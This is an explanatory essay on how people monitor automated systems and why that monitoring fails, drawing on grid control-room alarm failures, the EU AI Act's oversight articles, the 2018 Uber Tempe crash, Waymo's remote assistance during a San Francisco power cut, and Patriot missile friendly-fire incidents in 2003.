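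The requirement sets no deadline for the notification. A monitor that checked once an hour could leave operators without alarms for 59 minutes and still appear to comply. The half-hour assessment partly compensates for this, because an operator who has to study the grid every 30 minutes should notice that a line is out, provided that the assessment doesn't depend on the same failed computers.

A separate requirement covers the kind of failure MISO had. Companies must have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind their assessments and for telling operators what that quality is. Operators should then be able to see when an estimator has an unacceptable error or has stopped running.

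The project behind these rules began in 2009, six years after the blackout, and in April 2015 NERC's standards committee appointed a new team to define its scope, according to NERC's *2009-02 RTMAC SAR White Paper* (2015). But a basic alarm process monitor is a small piece of software that a company could have installed within weeks of reading the Task Force's report.

Control rooms still have trouble with the systems they depend on. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026), a June notice, announces two new case reports. One concerns a "SCADA Failover Event". A failover is a switch to a backup, the same kind of switch that took down FirstEnergy's second server. The other report concerns a loss of telecommunications, which a heartbeat can detect but not prevent, and which NERC attributes to a lack of oversight of a contractor.

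### AI in the control room

Grid operators are now considering software that would do part of the interpreting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which notes how complex the grid has become.

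Faster advice would have been useful in Ohio, where the operators had many clues but didn't put them together. A program that compared AEP's calls at 14:32 and 15:19 with the line data FirstEnergy's system was still collecting might have found the pattern by 15:20, about 25 minutes before the operators did. There is a good argument for such tools, since a longer gap in monitoring is also tolerable when operators can decide faster.

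Learned models can fail without reporting an error. MISO's state estimator checked its answer against the measurements, and when the two disagreed, it reported an error or gave no solution. A learned model will normally produce a recommendation from any input, including data that stopped updating an hour ago, unless its designers add a similar check. A model that ranks alarms could also keep running and pass every heartbeat test while ranking the important alarm too low for anyone to see. NERC's rule on alarm processors covers a failure of the processor, but it is unclear whether a bad ranking would count as one.

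The industry is still working out how to test for this. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes a project by a power-industry research institute, with NERC among the founding members. The project aims to produce a framework of failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and an open-source toolkit for assessing whether an application is ready for use.

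Binding rules have developed more slowly. As of August 2026, no American state utility commission had addressed the use of AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry. NERC's existing standards apply to companies that use AI. NERC's cybersecurity rules require companies to control and assess changes to critical systems, which may be hard when a supplier updates its model every few weeks.

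### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general duties for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating and in certain other critical infrastructure. The Act's preamble explains that a safety component directly protects the infrastructure or people but is not necessary for the system to function. That probably covers an AI program that warns of dangerous overloads, but not one that forecasts demand for the trading desk.

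Three articles of the Act bear on monitoring.

- Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Such logs help people to notice risks and to reconstruct an accident.
- Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to detect anomalies, guard against relying on it too readily, override it, and stop it in a safe state.
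- Article 26 applies to the deployer, such as a grid company. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

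None of these articles sets a maximum gap in monitoring or a deadline for noticing that the system has failed. Such limits would have to come from the maker's instructions, the deployer's own procedures or other rules for the sector. This flexibility is understandable because the law also covers recruitment and exam-marking software, where a day's gap may do no harm. But a company running a grid could also meet the general duty to monitor by checking the logs once a day, unless a more specific requirement applied.

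Whether a stop is safe also depends on what remains afterwards. Operators who switch off an AI alarm system have no working alarms, like FirstEnergy's staff at 14:15, but they know it. They can then check the screens themselves if they have practised and there are enough of them.

The duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including electricity supply.

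## Self-driving cars: from the safety driver in Tempe to remote supervision of fleets

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver's job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency. Unlike the operators in the Ohio control room, who had lost their alarms, she had a clear view of the road, and her steering wheel and brakes worked.

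The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### What the software detected

Uber's software used radar, lidar and cameras to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. Its designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

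| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Class switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path is stationary or along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", with no earlier positions | Looking down |
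| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Hold continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has taken the wheel | Steers left at 39 mph |

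The sensors tracked the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

Uber had added the one-second hold because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The hold gave the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the hold began. By the time it ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

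Nineteen minutes before the crash, the safety driver took control three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging, but the last alert sounded only a fifth of a second before impact.

### Where the driver was looking

The driver's account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the entire trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction then. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Although Uber had a driver in the seat throughout, she was watching the road for at most 66% of that time.

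Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

The NTSB calculates that the pedestrian would have been in an attentive driver's normal field of view from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left a curve. The driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. Assuming she needed one second to recognise the danger and move her foot, she could safely have looked away for at most 0.9 seconds. If we count from the radar's first detection instead, she had 3.5 seconds to start braking and could have looked away for up to 2.5 seconds. All seven of her longer looks away exceeded both limits.

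A gap of 0.9 seconds is short even for a conscientious driver. Uber also required its drivers to record unusual events on the tablet, which could take their eyes off the road for about that long.

### The backups that Uber had given up

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a driver and a second person in the passenger seat, who monitored the car's path on a laptop and made notes. Uber then installed the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that this let it increase the number of test vehicles.

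The NTSB regards the second person as a lost layer of protection, because that person could have noticed a hazard and reminded the driver of her duties. Someone working on a laptop can't watch the road the whole time, but few drivers would stream a show next to a colleague, and preventing that kind of distraction may have been the greater benefit.

The car also had a camera pointing at the driver. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

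Reviewing even a small random sample of trips would have been a strong check on habitual phone use. The Tempe safety driver had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. If a driver used a phone on each of 73 trips, supervisors who reviewed a random 2% of trips would have a 77% chance of seeing at least one violation, and reviewing 5% would raise that chance to 98%. Such reviews can't prevent a crash on the trip in progress, though.

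The software would have switched off at once if the driver had unbuckled her seat belt, so the car did check that she was in her seat. Nothing in the car checked whether she was paying attention while she drove.

The third missing backup was the car's own emergency brake. Uber's test car was a Volvo sold with automatic braking for pedestrians. Uber disabled this feature whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

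The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### Why people stop noticing

Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reported a test of it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, people watched a pointer on a blank clock face move one step each second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. This decline in the ability to notice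 rare events is called the vigilance decrement.

Teichner (1974) compared many such experiments in *The Detection of a Simple Visual Signal as a Function of Time of Watch* and concluded that at least half of the loss occurs within the first 15 minutes. It can come faster when the signal is hard to see. In *Visual Sustained Attention* (1983), Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang found a decline within five minutes when people had to pick out blurred digits.

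The vigilance decrement explains only part of what happened in Tempe. Mackworth's volunteers were watching the pointer for a slight signal. In Tempe, a police officer who repeated the approach at night could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away. The show was also already playing when the car reached the public road, so the driver's attention did not simply fade as the drive went on.

The NTSB blames automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while software monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch any problems the software missed. They caught about a third of these when the software's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths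 when it kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

That last result suggests that competing tasks cause much of the decline in monitoring. The driver in Tempe had brought such a task with her. She also had little reason to expect trouble, since Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. As the software improves, its failures become rarer and people get worse at catching them. The crews of Patriot missile batteries faced the same danger in 2003.

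### Attention alarms and shorter shifts

One might reply that the only problem in Tempe was an unsupervised driver, and that a camera and a shorter shift would have fixed it. Uber made both changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a break after two, and put a second person back in the car.

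An attention alarm like this would probably have prevented the Tempe crash. A chime after three seconds would have sounded about three seconds before impact, and a driver who looked up and braked within a second might just have stopped in time. Earlier chimes would have been more useful. At least seven would have sounded in the last three minutes, and one during the 26.5-second look would have given a supervisor more than 20 minutes to call the driver.

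Shorter shifts would have helped less. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. But Uber's new two-hour limit is four times as long as Mackworth's watch periods, and the Tempe driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes before the crash.

There is good evidence that monitoring drivers' attention does not ensure that they will intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. At the end, the car approached a stationary car or a large bag in its lane and did not avoid it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object,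 apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

An attention alarm therefore has the same weakness as any heartbeat signal. It can show that the driver's eyes point forward, but not that she is ready to act. Each driver in the experiment faced only one staged conflict, so the 28% figure is not a crash rate for ordinary roads. Still, the result means that a company can't assume a driver who passes every gaze check is a fully working backup.

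### One assistant for many cars

Operators of driverless taxis use remote staff instead of a person in the driver's seat. In live supervision, a person watches a car's cameras continuously and can intervene at any moment. With help on request, the car drives itself and contacts a person when its software can't resolve a question. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a team of "fleet response" agents to provide help on request. The report adds that robotaxi companies differ in how much they use remote staff to monitor and control their cars.

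One person cannot easily supervise several cars live. Someone who watches ten cars in rotation, for two seconds each, leaves each one unwatched for 18 seconds at a time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. A remote supervisor would therefore need to watch a single car continuously, and the radio link would add a delay.

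Help on request needs far fewer people, but it works only if the software detects that it is in difficulty. In Tempe, Uber's software treated its plan as safe until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a request for help from the same software would have come too late. Remote assistants are useful when a car can stop and wait for an answer, but for sudden hazards the software has to monitor itself.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, told CNBC in November 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were in contact with an assistant for 2% to 4% of their driving time. At 3%, 20 cars would take up an average of 60% of one assistant's time, which seems to leave a comfortable margin.

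### How many requests a team can answer

Averages don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. A hypothetical fleet of 400 cars has 20 assistants. Each car normally asks for help once every 20 minutes of driving, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The fleet sends about 20 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 40. If the requests arrive independently, fewer than one in 100 has to wait.

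The number of simultaneous requests that a team can resolve within a given time is

assistants × time allowed ÷ time per request

If each request takes 30 seconds and must be finished within one minute, 20 assistants can handle 40 simultaneous requests, which is a tenth of the fleet. If all 400 cars send requests at the same time, the last ones wait nine and a half minutes before an assistant looks at them.

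A power cut can produce a longer overload. Suppose the traffic lights go dark and each car now asks for help after every five minutes of driving. With no waiting, the fleet would send about 73 requests a minute, but the staff can still answer only 40. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40 requests a minute. Each car then repeats a ten-minute cycle in which it drives for five minutes, waits for four and a half and gets help for 30 seconds, so 200 of the 400 cars are stationary at any moment.

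The company would need about 37 assistants to keep up, nearly twice its normal staff. It could also change the software so that each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving instead of every five. The fleet would then send about 38 requests a minute, just within what 20 people can answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had an overload of this kind on Saturday 20 December 2025. A power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point and knocked out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes social media videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

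Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may still ask a person to confirm that its choice is the safest. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo's figure counts only successful crossings, so calculating a failure rate would also require the number of cars that got stuck.

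Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. This could have made matters worse, because a car without a connection can't get help from its remote assistants, however many are on duty. One event thus increased the demand for help and may have weakened the connection needed to provide it, as in a common-cause failure. A staffing plan that assumes an average day and independent requests does not allow for this.

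The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard for assistants who treat each car as a separate case. The calculation in my queue example would then be too optimistic, because answering one car's request would not free it if another robotaxi was blocking its way.

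Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Waymo then announced a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. If the cars send fewer confirmation requests as a result, the queue will be shorter, as in the invented fleet. But the checks existed because a second opinion was sometimes useful, and with fewer checks, the cars rely more on their software at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

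Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require a company that handles a blackout badly to prove that it can handle an earthquake. Cars that stop during an earthquake could cause harm by blocking fire engines and ambulances.

### What a car must do when its link fails

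Regulators call the fallback state of a self-driving car its minimal-risk condition. A March 2018 Arizona order, quoted by the NTSB, defines it as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that the car reaches when its driving system fails.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch each car continuously, but the car must maintain a sufficiently stable and protected radio link. If the link breaks or an intruder gains access to it, the car must put itself into a minimal-risk condition.

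The German Act requires a car to stop if it loses the link to its remote supervisor, but doesn't specify how many seconds the link must be down before it counts as broken. A very short limit would make cars stop whenever they briefly lost signal, such as in a tunnel.

The rule works well when one car loses its link, because a single parked car does little harm. But if a whole city's mobile network fails, every car has to stop at about the same time. The relays in the 2003 blackout had a similar weakness. Letting the cars drive on to a quiet street or a depot would block less traffic, but only if their software can do so safely without help.

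UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

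According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the draft relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, a documented safety case, and monitoring and reporting of cars in use. It contains little about remote staff. The text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The proposal would add separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that negotiators have listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects the first version does not address.

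The United States is still consulting. Its road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for comments on a parallel UN text to help form the government's position. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*.

The UN draft calls the fallback state a "mitigated risk condition" and requires makers to report certain failures to reach it. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, notes that the draft does not require a report when a car reaches this condition but stops in an unsafe place. On that reading, a robotaxi that stopped across a junction during a blackout could count as having reached its fallback state, and its maker would not have to report the stop as a failure to reach it.

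## Patriot batteries in 2003: operators who watched but could not check

The two soldiers who operate a Patriot missile battery sit in a closed compartment on a truck and see aircraft only as symbols on a radar screen. They cannot look outside to check what the screen shows, as a safety driver can by looking up from a phone at the road. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar.

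### How a battery decides to fire

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies each one by characteristics such as its flight profile and its response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The computer treats a missing answer as a sign that the object is hostile.

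In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the crew does nothing, semi-automatic mode may let a real missile through, and automatic mode may destroy a friendly aircraft.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to approve each step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

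The Patriot batteries' job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas and that none of the nine caused damage.

### The Tornado, 23 March

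The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings on how a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

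The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. A ground check before engine start had shown it working, but the Board saw no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The Patriot computer treated the lack of a reply as a sign of danger, whereas the grid operators in Ohio had taken silence to mean that all was well.

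The battery could not try a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. They might not have helped if the Tornado's equipment had lost all power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

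The Board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but they lead to different conclusions about what the crew could have done. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to open the target's flight data, 30 to ask the neighbouring battery and 5 to decide (invented figures). The crew could do all of this in a minute, but in ten seconds they could at most glance at the data and decide.

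The Board believed that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. US investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, according to a US Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board reports that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system", so this time the pilot misidentified the battery.

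What happened inside the battery is less clear. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the Patriot system had apparently "prepared to fire". StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) makes the unconfirmed claim that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If that is true, nobody was at the screens to cancel a launch, however much time was available.

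Other pilots had similar encounters and were, in effect, monitoring the batteries. The historian Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, describes aircrews who had to manoeuvre sharply and call radar planes to get a Patriot battery to break its lock.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This arrangement was in place when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back from a bombing mission near Karbala.

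*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what the crew saw. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battery earlier in the war, but he relied on unnamed sources for the shootdown. The screens showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's position. Several batteries seemed to be tracking it, and battalion headquarters saw it too.

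An officer at headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Keeping the launchers on standby should have let people decide separately whether to fire, but the order to prepare had the same effect as an order to shoot.

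Hawley attributes the missile symbol to electromagnetic interference and says there was no missile. The interceptor has its own seeker, which searched for the missile and found White's jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* summarises the official inquiry, which instead concluded that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The inquiry gave no reason for the mistake. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made the events nearly impossible to reconstruct.

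The crew could have called up the target's speed, which might have shown whether it was a jet or a missile, but the battery fired before anyone could check. Riggs gives no exact time limit, only "precious seconds" before the predicted impact. If Hawley is right about the interference, checking the speed might not have identified the target, because the speed would have been that of a false track.

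On another battery's screen about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the second F/A-18 in White's flight changed to that of a missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources, but they had more time. They examined the flight data and did not fire.

### Missing data, wrong classification and undue trust

These incidents involved three failures with different remedies. The first was missing data. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries, Navy ships and radar planes lacked the links to share and compare what they tracked, so a battery could be "very much alone". Warnings also went unshared. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

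The second failure was misclassification. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because those criteria covered many types from around the world. The British Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had.

Missile warnings from even a very accurate classifier would have been unreliable in that airspace, because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken just 0.022% of those sorties for missiles, it would have produced nine false missiles, as many as there were real ones. A crew that trusted a missile symbol would then have been wrong half the time, even though the computer classified 99.978% of friendly flights correctly.

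Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks. With 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, about 4% of the missile symbols would have been genuine. This figure is rough because several batteries could display the same track.

The third failure was the crews' trust in the system. According to Hawley, the Army's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The soldiers had followed training that did not prepare them for the computer to be wrong.

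*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, looks for the cause much earlier, in how the armed forces buy software. Soldiers often test a system only when it is too late to change the design. The study cites an earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, when a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A timing error made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a break. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long.

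### Can training make supervision work?

Hawley argues that supervising an automatic weapon is a demanding skill. The operator has little to do for hours, so attention fades, as it does on other long watches. Then the operator has seconds to judge whether the computer is wrong, which requires knowing in depth how it classifies targets and what else is in the sky. More automation can therefore require more training. But after 1991, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training.

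On this view, a poorly trained crew makes a supervised weapon fully automatic in practice. Air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement similar to the one in the later US directive on autonomy in weapons. Hawley complains that the Army could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

A simpler explanation is that the batteries needed better identification equipment, and the evidence for this is strong in the Tornado case. The British Board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

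Even if IFF had worked on 99.9% of the 41,000 sorties, 41 flights would still have gone without it. IFF also does little to help crews recognize false ballistic missiles, because neither a real missile nor a track created by interference answers an IFF query. If White's jet was instead misidentified, as the official inquiry found, better identification might have saved him.

The day after White's death, the screen at the battery that had fired showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its commanders held their fire because they no longer trusted the system, according to Riggs's sources. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The equipment was the same as the day before, so the commanders' loss of trust explains the different decision.

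This supports Hawley's point about trust, but it is weaker evidence for training. The commanders had changed their minds after a disaster rather than a training course, and the southern battery that held its fire had more time. Distrust is also risky, because a crew that doubts every symbol may let a real missile through.

Hawley himself doubts how much training can achieve, calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". A skilled crew with a minute can compare the flight data with other sources and ask another battery. With ten seconds, even an excellent crew depends mostly on the classification criteria, the IFF equipment and what the system does if nobody intervenes. Better training and better equipment would have helped at different points, but neither would have been enough alone.

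### What changed afterwards

As a first remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get approval against a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, and the batteries fired no more interceptors. The Air Force still held the authority to approve launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

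*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control the Army later added, called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. It makes not firing the default again and, unlike the standby arrangement, doesn't rely on holding back the launchers. But a crew that hesitates or is out of action can't stop a real missile.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The warning would alert aircrew to failures like the Tornado's, which happened without warning. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

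Training changed less than the equipment did. Courses now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the computer's classification. A research team also tested a more demanding programme, with expert instructors and repeated practice on difficult cases, and got positive results. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise the teaching. Its personnel system also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

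When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common, according to Hawley. The test crews were also badly prepared, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem lay in the software. After a later test, the Pentagon's chief tester, J. Michael Gilmore, concluded that Patriot needed operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". In 2017, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

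The problem extends beyond Patriot. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses a different system, shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss, and a near miss, to many causes, some systemic. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials called the shootdown preventable, despite the pressure of continuous missile and drone threats.

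## Autonomous weapons: what the rules require when the link is cut

The crew of a Patriot battery sit near their launchers and can prevent a launch by leaving them on standby, but the operator of an attack drone may be many kilometres away and can usually stop it only by radio. An enemy can jam that radio by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequencies.

A remotely operated weapon therefore needs a fallback state for when it loses its signal. It can land, turn back, crash, or carry on towards a target the operator has already chosen. It can also start choosing targets itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that such a weapon, once activated, attacks based on sensor data and a preset description of its targets. Its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

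Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep operating when their radio link is jammed. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" because the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

Jamming gives armies a reason to want weapons that can finish an attack without a link. Suppose a weapon hits its target on half the flights it can complete, and jamming cuts the link on 80% of flights (invented figures). If the weapon aborts whenever it loses the link, it succeeds on 10% of flights, so an army needs ten weapons for each hit. If it can finish equally well alone, the army needs two. A law that made every weapon abort when it lost contact would let the defender stop most attacks by jamming.

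Unlike a rocket or an insulin pump, an autonomous weapon has an opponent who gains from cutting its connection and will jam hardest around whatever is most worth protecting. A link that worked 99% of the time in training may therefore be down during most of the important attacks.

### Two answers to jamming in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones heavily, and both have adopted two ways around it. Some drones unwind a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly, which carries the picture and the commands. Radio jamming has no effect on the cable, so the operator can watch until impact, but the cable can snag or break and its length limits the drone's range. Other drones have terminal guidance, in which the operator picks the target on a screen and software steers the last stretch without needing the link.

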